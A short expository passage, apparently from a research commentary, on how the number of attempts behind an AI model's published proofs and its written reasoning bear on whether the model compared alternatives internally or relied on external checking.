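It would help to know how many attempts preceded each published result. If a model needed thousands of attempts per valid proof, the checking would account for much of its success. If it usually succeeded on the first attempt, little selection could have happened between attempts. Even then, it could have tried and abandoned several approaches in its written reasoning. Researchers would need both the complete reasoning and interventions on the hidden states to find out whether the model compared alternatives within a forward pass.
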